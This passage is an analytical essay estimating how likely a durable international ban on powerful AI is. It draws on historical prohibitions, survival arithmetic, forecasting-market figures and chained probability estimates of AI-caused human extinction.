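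In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Nine have them now. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb in response. The treaty is still a weak model for a plateau, because it limits how many countries have nuclear weapons and let five keep theirs, whereas a plateau would require that nobody ever build powerful AI.

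Many countries banned human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. In the same year, a European convention forbade changing the genes that people pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and he later spent about three years in prison. Most scientists condemned him and few tried to follow, so here too the prohibition survived a breach. But the taboo may be softening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

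Five of these six bans suffered a serious breach within about twenty years. Iraq, for example, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the treaty. The bans survived because each breach did limited harm. An AI ban could not survive a breach that produced a dangerous system, but it could survive smaller ones if its limits were low enough for inspectors to catch violators well before that point.

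### Technologies that people passed up

These six are famous, and there may be many more. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones nobody built. Later writers also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study.

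Some of them are striking. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, they abandoned most. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never left the drawing board. The English did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. (Supporters of a plateau may or may not take comfort from the fact that one of the longest bans on the list did not exist.)

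The cases vary a lot in quality. Nobody had much use for Teller's bomb. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further. In the longest deliberate case, a 250-year ban on firearms, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted guns without getting rid of them. They could do this because they had shut out most foreigners.

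Restraint has been more likely when a technology took a long time to build and made no money during development, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas thought that AI largely lacked these features. The public has since become warier of AI, but AI now makes far more money while it is still being developed.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, makes the related complaint that people who worry about AI had come to treat slowing it down as unthinkable without much thought. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone passed up substantial value because of harms that would have fallen on others.

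AI Impacts has investigated in detail three technologies that people held back from despite large incentives. According to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up even the experiments. Some countries have forgone $1 billion to $10 billion a year by refusing nuclear power. Not using challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, may have led to over $1 trillion in losses and 100,000 to a million deaths during Covid-19.

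These cases are good evidence that people sometimes refuse a technology worth trillions, but much weaker evidence that such refusals are permanent. The oldest dates from 1964, and none is complete. Britain infected volunteers with Covid-19 in 2021, and about thirty countries run nuclear reactors.

The challenge trials suggest how a ban might last even if few people felt strongly about it. An ethics board gets the blame if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. Officials who enforced an AI ban would be in a similar position. Lifting it could make them responsible for a catastrophe, while keeping it would bring only complaints from people who suspected that a cure had come late.

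AI Impacts also lists dietary restrictions but has not investigated them. These are the best evidence that a prohibition can last as long as a plateau requires, because Jews have avoided pork for well over two thousand years. However, pork has good substitutes, and a neighbour who eats it gains no power over those who don't.

The Christian ban on lending at interest is perhaps a closer parallel to an AI ban, because lending was very useful. A church council forbade it to the clergy in 325, and later councils extended the ban to everyone. As trade grew, merchants and theologians devised contracts that paid interest under other names, and by the nineteenth century the Vatican was telling confessors to leave ordinary lenders alone. The ban formally lasted about 1,500 years, but long before the end people obeyed it only in form, and an AI ban obeyed in that way would protect nobody.

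### The arithmetic of duration

If a ban has the same chance *h* of collapsing each year, it survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Time until half of such bans are gone | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 74% | 5% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 93% | 50% |
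| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

For a ban to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the risk of it ending in any given year must be about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. That includes the risk from wars, coups, depressions and charismatic opponents of the ban.

The six prohibitions give a rough idea of what is realistic. They have run for a combined 413 years, and none has collapsed. If the yearly risk of collapse were 1%, there would be only a 1.6% chance of this, so the risk for bans of this sort is probably lower. But the chance would be 29% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 75% if it were 0.07%. A ban would have a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years at the first of these two rates and a 50% chance at the second, and the record is too short to distinguish well between them.

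It is also biased, because these bans are well known partly for having survived. Three that did not survive are France's first abolition of slavery (8 years), American Prohibition (13 years), and the 1899 declaration against poison-gas shells, which had lost all force by the time armies were using gas in the First World War (16 years). Adding them gives three collapses in 450 years, or 0.67% a year. At that rate, half of all bans would collapse within about a century, and one in 800 would last a millennium. A more thorough search for failures would give a higher rate.

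The analysis above counts only the collapse of prohibitions. If a single successful breach would be fatal, as it might be with superintelligence, *h* should also include the yearly chance of such a breach.

### Whether the risk would fall or rise

The yearly risk of a ban collapsing would not stay constant, and over centuries, whether it rises or falls matters more than where it starts. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every twenty years as people get used to the ban, the ban has about a 75% chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% but doubles every twenty years, the ban has a 50% chance of collapsing within 93 years.

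There are decent reasons to expect the risk of a ban collapsing to fall at first. Investors would have taken their losses, engineers would have found other work, and the skills needed for huge training runs would fade. Children would grow up thinking of powerful AI as something decent people don't build, much as people now think of human cloning. Survival is also some evidence that a ban will last, because weak bans tend to fail early.

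A ban could last the thousands of years a plateau needs even if the taboo behind it hardened slowly. If the annual risk of failure were 1% in a ban's tenth year and fell in inverse proportion to its age, to 0.1% in the hundredth year, a ban that had reached ten years would have a 63% chance of reaching a thousand. It would still fail eventually. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) uses the same mathematics to discuss civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. Unless the chance of breaking out of that pattern shrinks to zero fast enough, something will eventually break it.

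The temptation to break the ban would grow over time. Machines and better weapons made slavery and poison gas less useful to those who had given them up. But the compute needed for a dangerous AI would keep falling, if only slowly, so the ban would have to restrain a few rich companies at first and eventually a great many people. Each generation would also have to accept the danger on the word of ancestors who had never seen it either, because a ban that worked perfectly would produce no disasters to remind people of its purpose.

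So the risk probably falls for some decades and then rises. If the ban also stops research into better algorithms and cheaper chips, the taboo has time to strengthen. Otherwise, it has to strengthen fast enough to hold against a technology that improves every year, which no prohibition in the table has had to do for long.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a more general argument that no such ban can last. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect the direct route to a capability, they may reach it indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

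The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be possible in principle but too hard ever to develop, which for AI would be a technical plateau. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as other research continued, which would be a cultural plateau. The conjecture would not apply to a society that gave up research altogether. Bostrom dismisses that option in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as "exceedingly unpromising", and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particular dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium.

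*The Future of Humanity* sets out what anyone who predicts a deliberate halt to technological development would have to explain. Enough people must become unwilling to continue it. Their decision must bind every country and every underground group, and it must stand for tens of thousands of years. Whatever causes the halt must also not end it by transforming human life too much, as worldwide mind control would. A cultural plateau meets this last condition more easily, because it requires only that nobody build extremely powerful AI. It would hold even if people lived under constant surveillance and had lost nearly everything they valued about the old world.

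In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than Bostrom. They argue that people discover technologies in an order fixed by physics and economics, so a ban can only delay them. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. As evidence, they cite similar inventions made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and street grids.

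They also respond to the usual precedents. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning has been possible for only about one generation, and it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They say the real test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which countries did build.

The point about cloning is right and also applies to gene editing, but the point about simultaneous invention is weaker. Hall and Héroult were both trying to smelt aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their success shows that an invention comes quickly when many people want it and are free to look for it, but a ban takes away that freedom. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Mechanize's argument doesn't allow for the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together,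 and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. That is true, but it comes close to assuming what a plateau needs, which is for humanity to become that kind of civilisation before the ban fails.

Nuclear weapons fit both sides' arguments. Most countries that considered building them held back, which is hard to explain if competition alone determines whether countries build a weapon. But some countries did build them, and the completion conjecture requires only one country to do so.

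The conjecture has no deadline, so a record of a few centuries could not settle whether it is true. For the same reason, it is less of a threat to a plateau than it seems. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with the next few thousand years, and a ban could last that long even if the conjecture is correct.

### A ban as bought time

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban don't expect it to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, given enough time, researchers would find much more efficient ways to create AI or some rogue group would get round the ban. Keeping humanity where it is forever would probably take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They wouldn't want that even if it were easy, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they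 wish.

Some supporters of a ban want to use the time to make people smarter. Biotechnology might raise human intelligence enough for researchers to build a safe superintelligence on the first attempt, without the trial and error that science now relies on. This plan is a long pause rather than a plateau. If it worked, the ban would keep people alive until researchers solved alignment, which would then secure humanity's survival.

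The ban in this plan is much more likely to last. If a ban has a 0.67% chance of ending each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting eighty years, compared with about 0.1% for a thousand. Bostrom also thinks buying a little time can help, even if every dangerous technology will eventually arrive, because protective technologies may arrive first. He adds that delay doesn't solve the problem where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

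An obvious way to make people smarter is heritable gene editing, so supporters of this way out might have to persuade the world to drop its taboo on that while keeping its taboo on powerful AI. Edited children would also need about twenty-five years to grow up and learn the field, and several rounds of improvement could take most of a century. Smarter people might find it easier to align AI, but some might also find it easier to build AI on a few old chips, and a single group could do so before the others were ready.

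A ban that everyone expects to end may also be harder to keep. Companies could hold on to their staff and designs, and politicians could argue each year that it was time to lift the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that people will accept a sacrifice more readily if they think it leads to something better. Both effects seem real, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

### Institutions that AI might preserve

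The figures above come from institutions run by people, who die, forget, quarrel and change their minds. The average national constitution written since 1789 has lasted less than twenty years. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by advanced AI could last for millions or even billions of years. It could keep many exact copies of its founders' aims and correct any that drifted from the rest. Its AI staff would never age or need successors, and could watch for rebellion without tiring or taking bribes.

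This idea is speculative. Holden Karnofsky used it to argue that this century may be the most important in history, but he devoted Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* to the part about lasting stability and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Still, it is the only serious proposal for getting a ban's yearly risk down to 0.01% or below.

A society on a plateau can't easily use AI to enforce its ban. Finnveden and his co-authors had in mind AI that could reliably do everything a government's human staff can do, without supervision. AI that could govern the world for a million years could surely also threaten it, so building it would break the ban. The builders would also have to be sure that the AI shared their aims. If they could do that, they would have solved the alignment problem and would need a ban much less.

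A milder version would use only the AI that a ban left in place. The models of 2026 could already help a good deal with dull work such as reading shipping records, comparing power bills with declared data centres and flagging suspicious research. They might well lower the yearly risk in a ban's early decades. But the ban would forbid anyone to improve them, so over centuries, people who wanted to evade it could study the same unchanging models for as long as they liked. Because chips wear out, governments would also have to keep some factories making AI chips just to keep the models running.

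Bostrom describes a way to get a similar result with less advanced machines. He thinks a plateau could last if a very stable political system arose, supported by much greater powers of surveillance and population control, and chose to keep things as they were. Such a government might enforce an AI ban for a very long time. It would be just as able to keep every other policy it started with, including mistaken and cruel ones, and its subjects could not vote it out.

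## Estimates of the probability

Cappelen and colleagues treat a cultural plateau as one of four layers of safety, so even a small chance that it holds lowers the chance that AI destroys humanity.

They compare the layers to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity tosses them in order until one lands heads, which means it survives. If all four land tails, AI destroys humanity. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. For a pessimist who gives every layer a 10% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 65.6%. For an "alignment fan", who has more faith in alignment than in the other layers, it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

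| Chance that the layer holds | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance of destruction** | 65.6% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% |
| Chance of destruction with no cultural plateau | 72.9% | 12.5% | 27.0% | 68.4% |

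The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from its numbers. A layer with a 30% chance of holding cuts the risk left by the other layers by 30%, however reliable they are.

These inputs are illustrative. Cappelen and colleagues invented the characters to show how the calculation works and how far apart reasonable people's estimates can be. They conclude only that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus had a combined 80% chance of holding, alignment and oversight would need a combined chance of at least 75% to bring the chance of destruction down to 5%.

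The paper contains two minor errors. For a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each layer a chance between 5% and 25%, it puts the lowest chance of destruction at roughly 24%. The correct figure is 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 32%. (A figure of 24% would be right for layers with a 30% chance.) The paper also says that a strong optimist, who gives each layer 90%, thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as a pessimist who gives each layer 10% does. That number is the ratio between their chances of destruction, and the optimist thinks survival is only about three times as likely.

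### Forecasts of treaties, caps and pauses

Forecasters have apparently not tried to predict a centuries-long ban, but they have predicted several things that might come before one.

The most direct question asks whether the United States and China will agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. It appears in a list on *US restricts compute before 2026?*, a page on Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, has stricter terms. The moratorium would have to be binding and enforced, and include the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, unless a smaller coalition undertook to force it on everyone else.

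Other forecasting questions cover weaker measures. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes one on whether the United States and China will be party to any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", so monitoring alone would be enough. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether they will sign such a treaty. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) covers restrictions that Congress might adopt for other reasons, such as saving electricity. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts predicted when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

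| Event | Forecast made | Forecasters | Chance | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% | A pause, a ban or perhaps a looser limit |
| Enforced international moratorium before 2034 | March 2026 | Very few | 23% | A pause or a ban |
| US and China party to a treaty | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Monitoring |
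| US and China sign a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 | Monitoring |
| US restrictions on compute capacity before 2050 | June 2026 | 106 | 40% | A cap for any reason |
| Government restricts a first release by 2030 | May–June 2026 | Expert panel | 50% (median) | A restriction on one system |

The two forecasts of a halt, 9% and 23%, agree fairly well, because each comes to between 3% and 4% a year when spread evenly over the period it covers. If that rate held, the chance of such an agreement by 2050 would be a little over half, provided nobody had built a dangerous system first. But an agreement that collapsed after a year would apparently count, so these are forecasts of a pause at least as much as of a ban.

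The estimates are also uncertain. One group's figures are more than twice the other's. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, which usually requires ratification, but that explains little of the gap. Each group had only about twenty people, so a few very high estimates could account for much of it.

The compute forecasts are inconsistent. In Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, 52 forecasters put the chance of American restrictions before 2050 at 30% if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and at 15% if they don't. The overall chance must lie between 15% and 30%, yet forecasters who answered the question without that condition put it at 42% in December 2024 and 40% in June 2026. The conditional forecast still suggests that people expect governments to react to stronger AI.

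Experts may be no better at this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the results of expert surveys depend heavily on who takes part and how the questions are framed. In a 2025 survey it cites, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance. Experts who disagree this much about the pace of AI will also disagree about how much time governments have to adopt a ban.

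Foreign-policy specialists expect little from governments. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses to a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran from April to June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent the governance of AI would be in 2035, on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries followed common rules with enforcement. The median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50. The largest group thought that a deal between the United States and China was the likeliest way to get a binding agreement among many countries. (Most respondents lived in North America, so the survey says little about what Chinese experts expect.)

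All these forecasts predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the September bills and Burnham's warning in November. Forecasters might well give higher probabilities today, though they might give lower ones for 2029 because the United States and China have since held two summits without agreeing to limit development.

### A 2023 estimate that people would slow AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. One condition was that human regulation would not derail progress. They gave this a 70% chance, leaving a 30% chance that people would slow AI enough to miss the date. They also gave a 10% chance that early AIs would cause a delay themselves, perhaps by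 warning people of the danger.

Their estimates for 2100 are more relevant to a plateau, because by then a delay of ten or twenty years would no longer matter and only a durable halt could prevent such AI. They put the chance of derailment by regulation at 10%. The drop from 30% roughly indicates how much of the slowing they expected to be temporary. Even a halt that lasted until 2100 would be short for a plateau.

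The rest of their calculation has held up poorly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039. That is fifty times the 2023 estimate, and for a date four years earlier. However, the panel's definition is easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people.

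Events since 2023 are mixed evidence about the 30% estimate. American states have passed laws on disclosure and audits. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so a government can act quickly against a particular system. But no government has halted AI development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also advised readers who expected such AI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of derailment substantially, because less time would remain for anything to intervene. More people have reason to take that advice now than in 2023.

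### A chain of five steps

A plateau can be broken into steps in the same way. The numbers in the next table are illustrative, and each is conditional on the steps above it succeeding and on there being no technical plateau. The last column starts with the hopeful numbers and makes one step doubtful at a time.

| Step | Hopeful | Doubtful | Result if only this step is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
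| Decision-makers come to share the belief that the danger outweighs the benefits | 80% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Leading governments adopt a ban | 70% | 30% | 5.8% |
| Rival states agree to stop together | 60% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Monitoring works | 80% | 50% | 8.4% |
| The ban endures for 1,000 years | 50% | 5% | 1.3% |
| **All five** | **13.4%** | **0.06%** | |

The estimate for endurance affects the result most. Replacing the hopeful estimate with the doubtful one cuts the hopeful result to a tenth of its value, while doing the same for monitoring cuts it by less than half. This is partly because the range for endurance is so wide. The two estimates imply yearly risks of collapse of about 0.07% and 0.3%, and the range includes both because the history of prohibitions is too short to tell them apart.

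If the ban only has to last eighty years, the same yearly risks give it a 95% or 79% chance of enduring, and the overall estimates become about 25% and 0.9%. Agreement between rival states then matters most, since it alone can change the result threefold. Agreement between the United States and China is therefore the main concern for a long pause, but a plateau depends at least as much on what happens after the treaty.

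With these numbers, even the hopeful chain gives a 13.4% chance of a plateau, less than half the cultural plateau fan's 30%. Replacing the fan's 30% with 13.4% raises the chance of destruction from 47.9% to 59.2%.

The chain leaves out time. Every step before endurance has to happen before somebody builds the dangerous system, so even a widely shared belief in the risk would not help if it came too late. An earlier report, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, examines whether the United States and China could become sufficiently aware of the risk while an agreement could still meaningfully reduce it.

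### Faults of multi-step estimates

Multiplying many chances nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps with a 70% chance each have only a 3% chance of all succeeding. Someone who split adoption into a House vote, a Senate vote and a president's signature could make a ban look much less likely without learning anything new. To avoid this, they would have to raise the chance of each later step to reflect the success of the earlier ones, which people often forget to do.

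Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver had imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be above 50%.

The same mistake could badly distort an estimate for a ban. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and each of the five steps has a 90% chance in a cautious world and a 10% chance in a reckless one. If we don't know which world we are in, each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives 3%. The right answer is about 30%, because a cautious world completes all five steps 59% of the time. Once the first step has succeeded, the world is probably cautious, and the chance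 of the second step rises to 82%.

A reason to raise the probability of one step can also be a reason to lower the probability of another. Someone who raises the chance of belief because AI will have become more frightening ought to lower the chance of monitoring, because monitoring will have become harder by then.

A chain also ignores other routes to the same result. In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic called the estimate unnecessarily "conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to go right together. The critic compared this to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but someone who required all five to be above average would estimate 3%. Similarly, a ban with a very low compute threshold could work even if inspectors missed some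 chips.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities and that their steps did not assume any particular kind of AI. To show that their framework could produce a large number, they had also run it for 2100 and got 41%. This fairly answers the charge that the method is a trick, but it does not show that every step was necessary.

Some steps towards a plateau are not necessary. Two leaders could agree to stop before their publics were convinced, or a coalition could impose a ban on a state that never accepted it. Governments could also try more than once. If they had time for three independent attempts at an agreement, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49%.

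Cappelen and colleagues' estimate has the same weakness, but there each added layer lowers the estimated risk to humanity, because they multiply chances of failure. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of failing would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. They suggest how someone might add "other survival stories", including odd ones such as people merging with AI, or hostile AIs being too busy holding one another in check to destroy humanity.

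The model also counts a ban that ends after eighty years as a failure, though the ban would give researchers eighty more years to work on alignment. For the alignment fan, the chance of destruction once both plateaus have failed is 30%. If the extra time raised alignment's chance of success from 50% to 75%, the chance of destruction would fall to 15%.

### How one accident could raise several steps

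A large accident is the clearest case of a single event that changes several steps. Cappelen and colleagues point out that it could help with both shared belief and coordination between rivals. The foreign-policy specialists seem to agree. Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% of them thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect.

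If the doubtful numbers describe a world without such an accident, the chance of a working ban in that world is 1.2%, without considering whether the ban would last. If an accident doubled the chances of belief, adoption and international agreement, to 80%, 60% and 40%, a working ban would be eight times as likely. If the accident also left a dangerous model in circulation, lowering the chance of effective monitoring from 50% to 40%, the chance of a working ban would be 7.7%, still more than six times as high as without the accident.

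The accident itself may be fairly likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Using the experts' figure, the overall chance of a working ban is 0.62 × 7.7% + 0.38 × 1.2%, or about 5.2%, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes from futures with an accident.

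This calculation is generous, because an event that killed 50 people might not double any of the probabilities. It also leaves the probability of endurance at 5%, so the chance of a thousand-year plateau is still only about 0.26%. An accident might strengthen the taboo and raise that figure, or it might produce a hasty ban that people regret once the fear passes.
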